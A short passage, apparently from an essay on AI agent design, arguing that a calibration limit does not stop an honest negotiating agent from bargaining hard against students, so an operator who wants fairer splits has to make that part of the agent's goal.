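This limit would not stop an agent from bargaining hard. A calibrated agent would still offer the students 30 instead of 50, because the students know exactly what they are accepting. An operator that wants its agent to leave people a larger share has to make that a separate part of the agent's goal.
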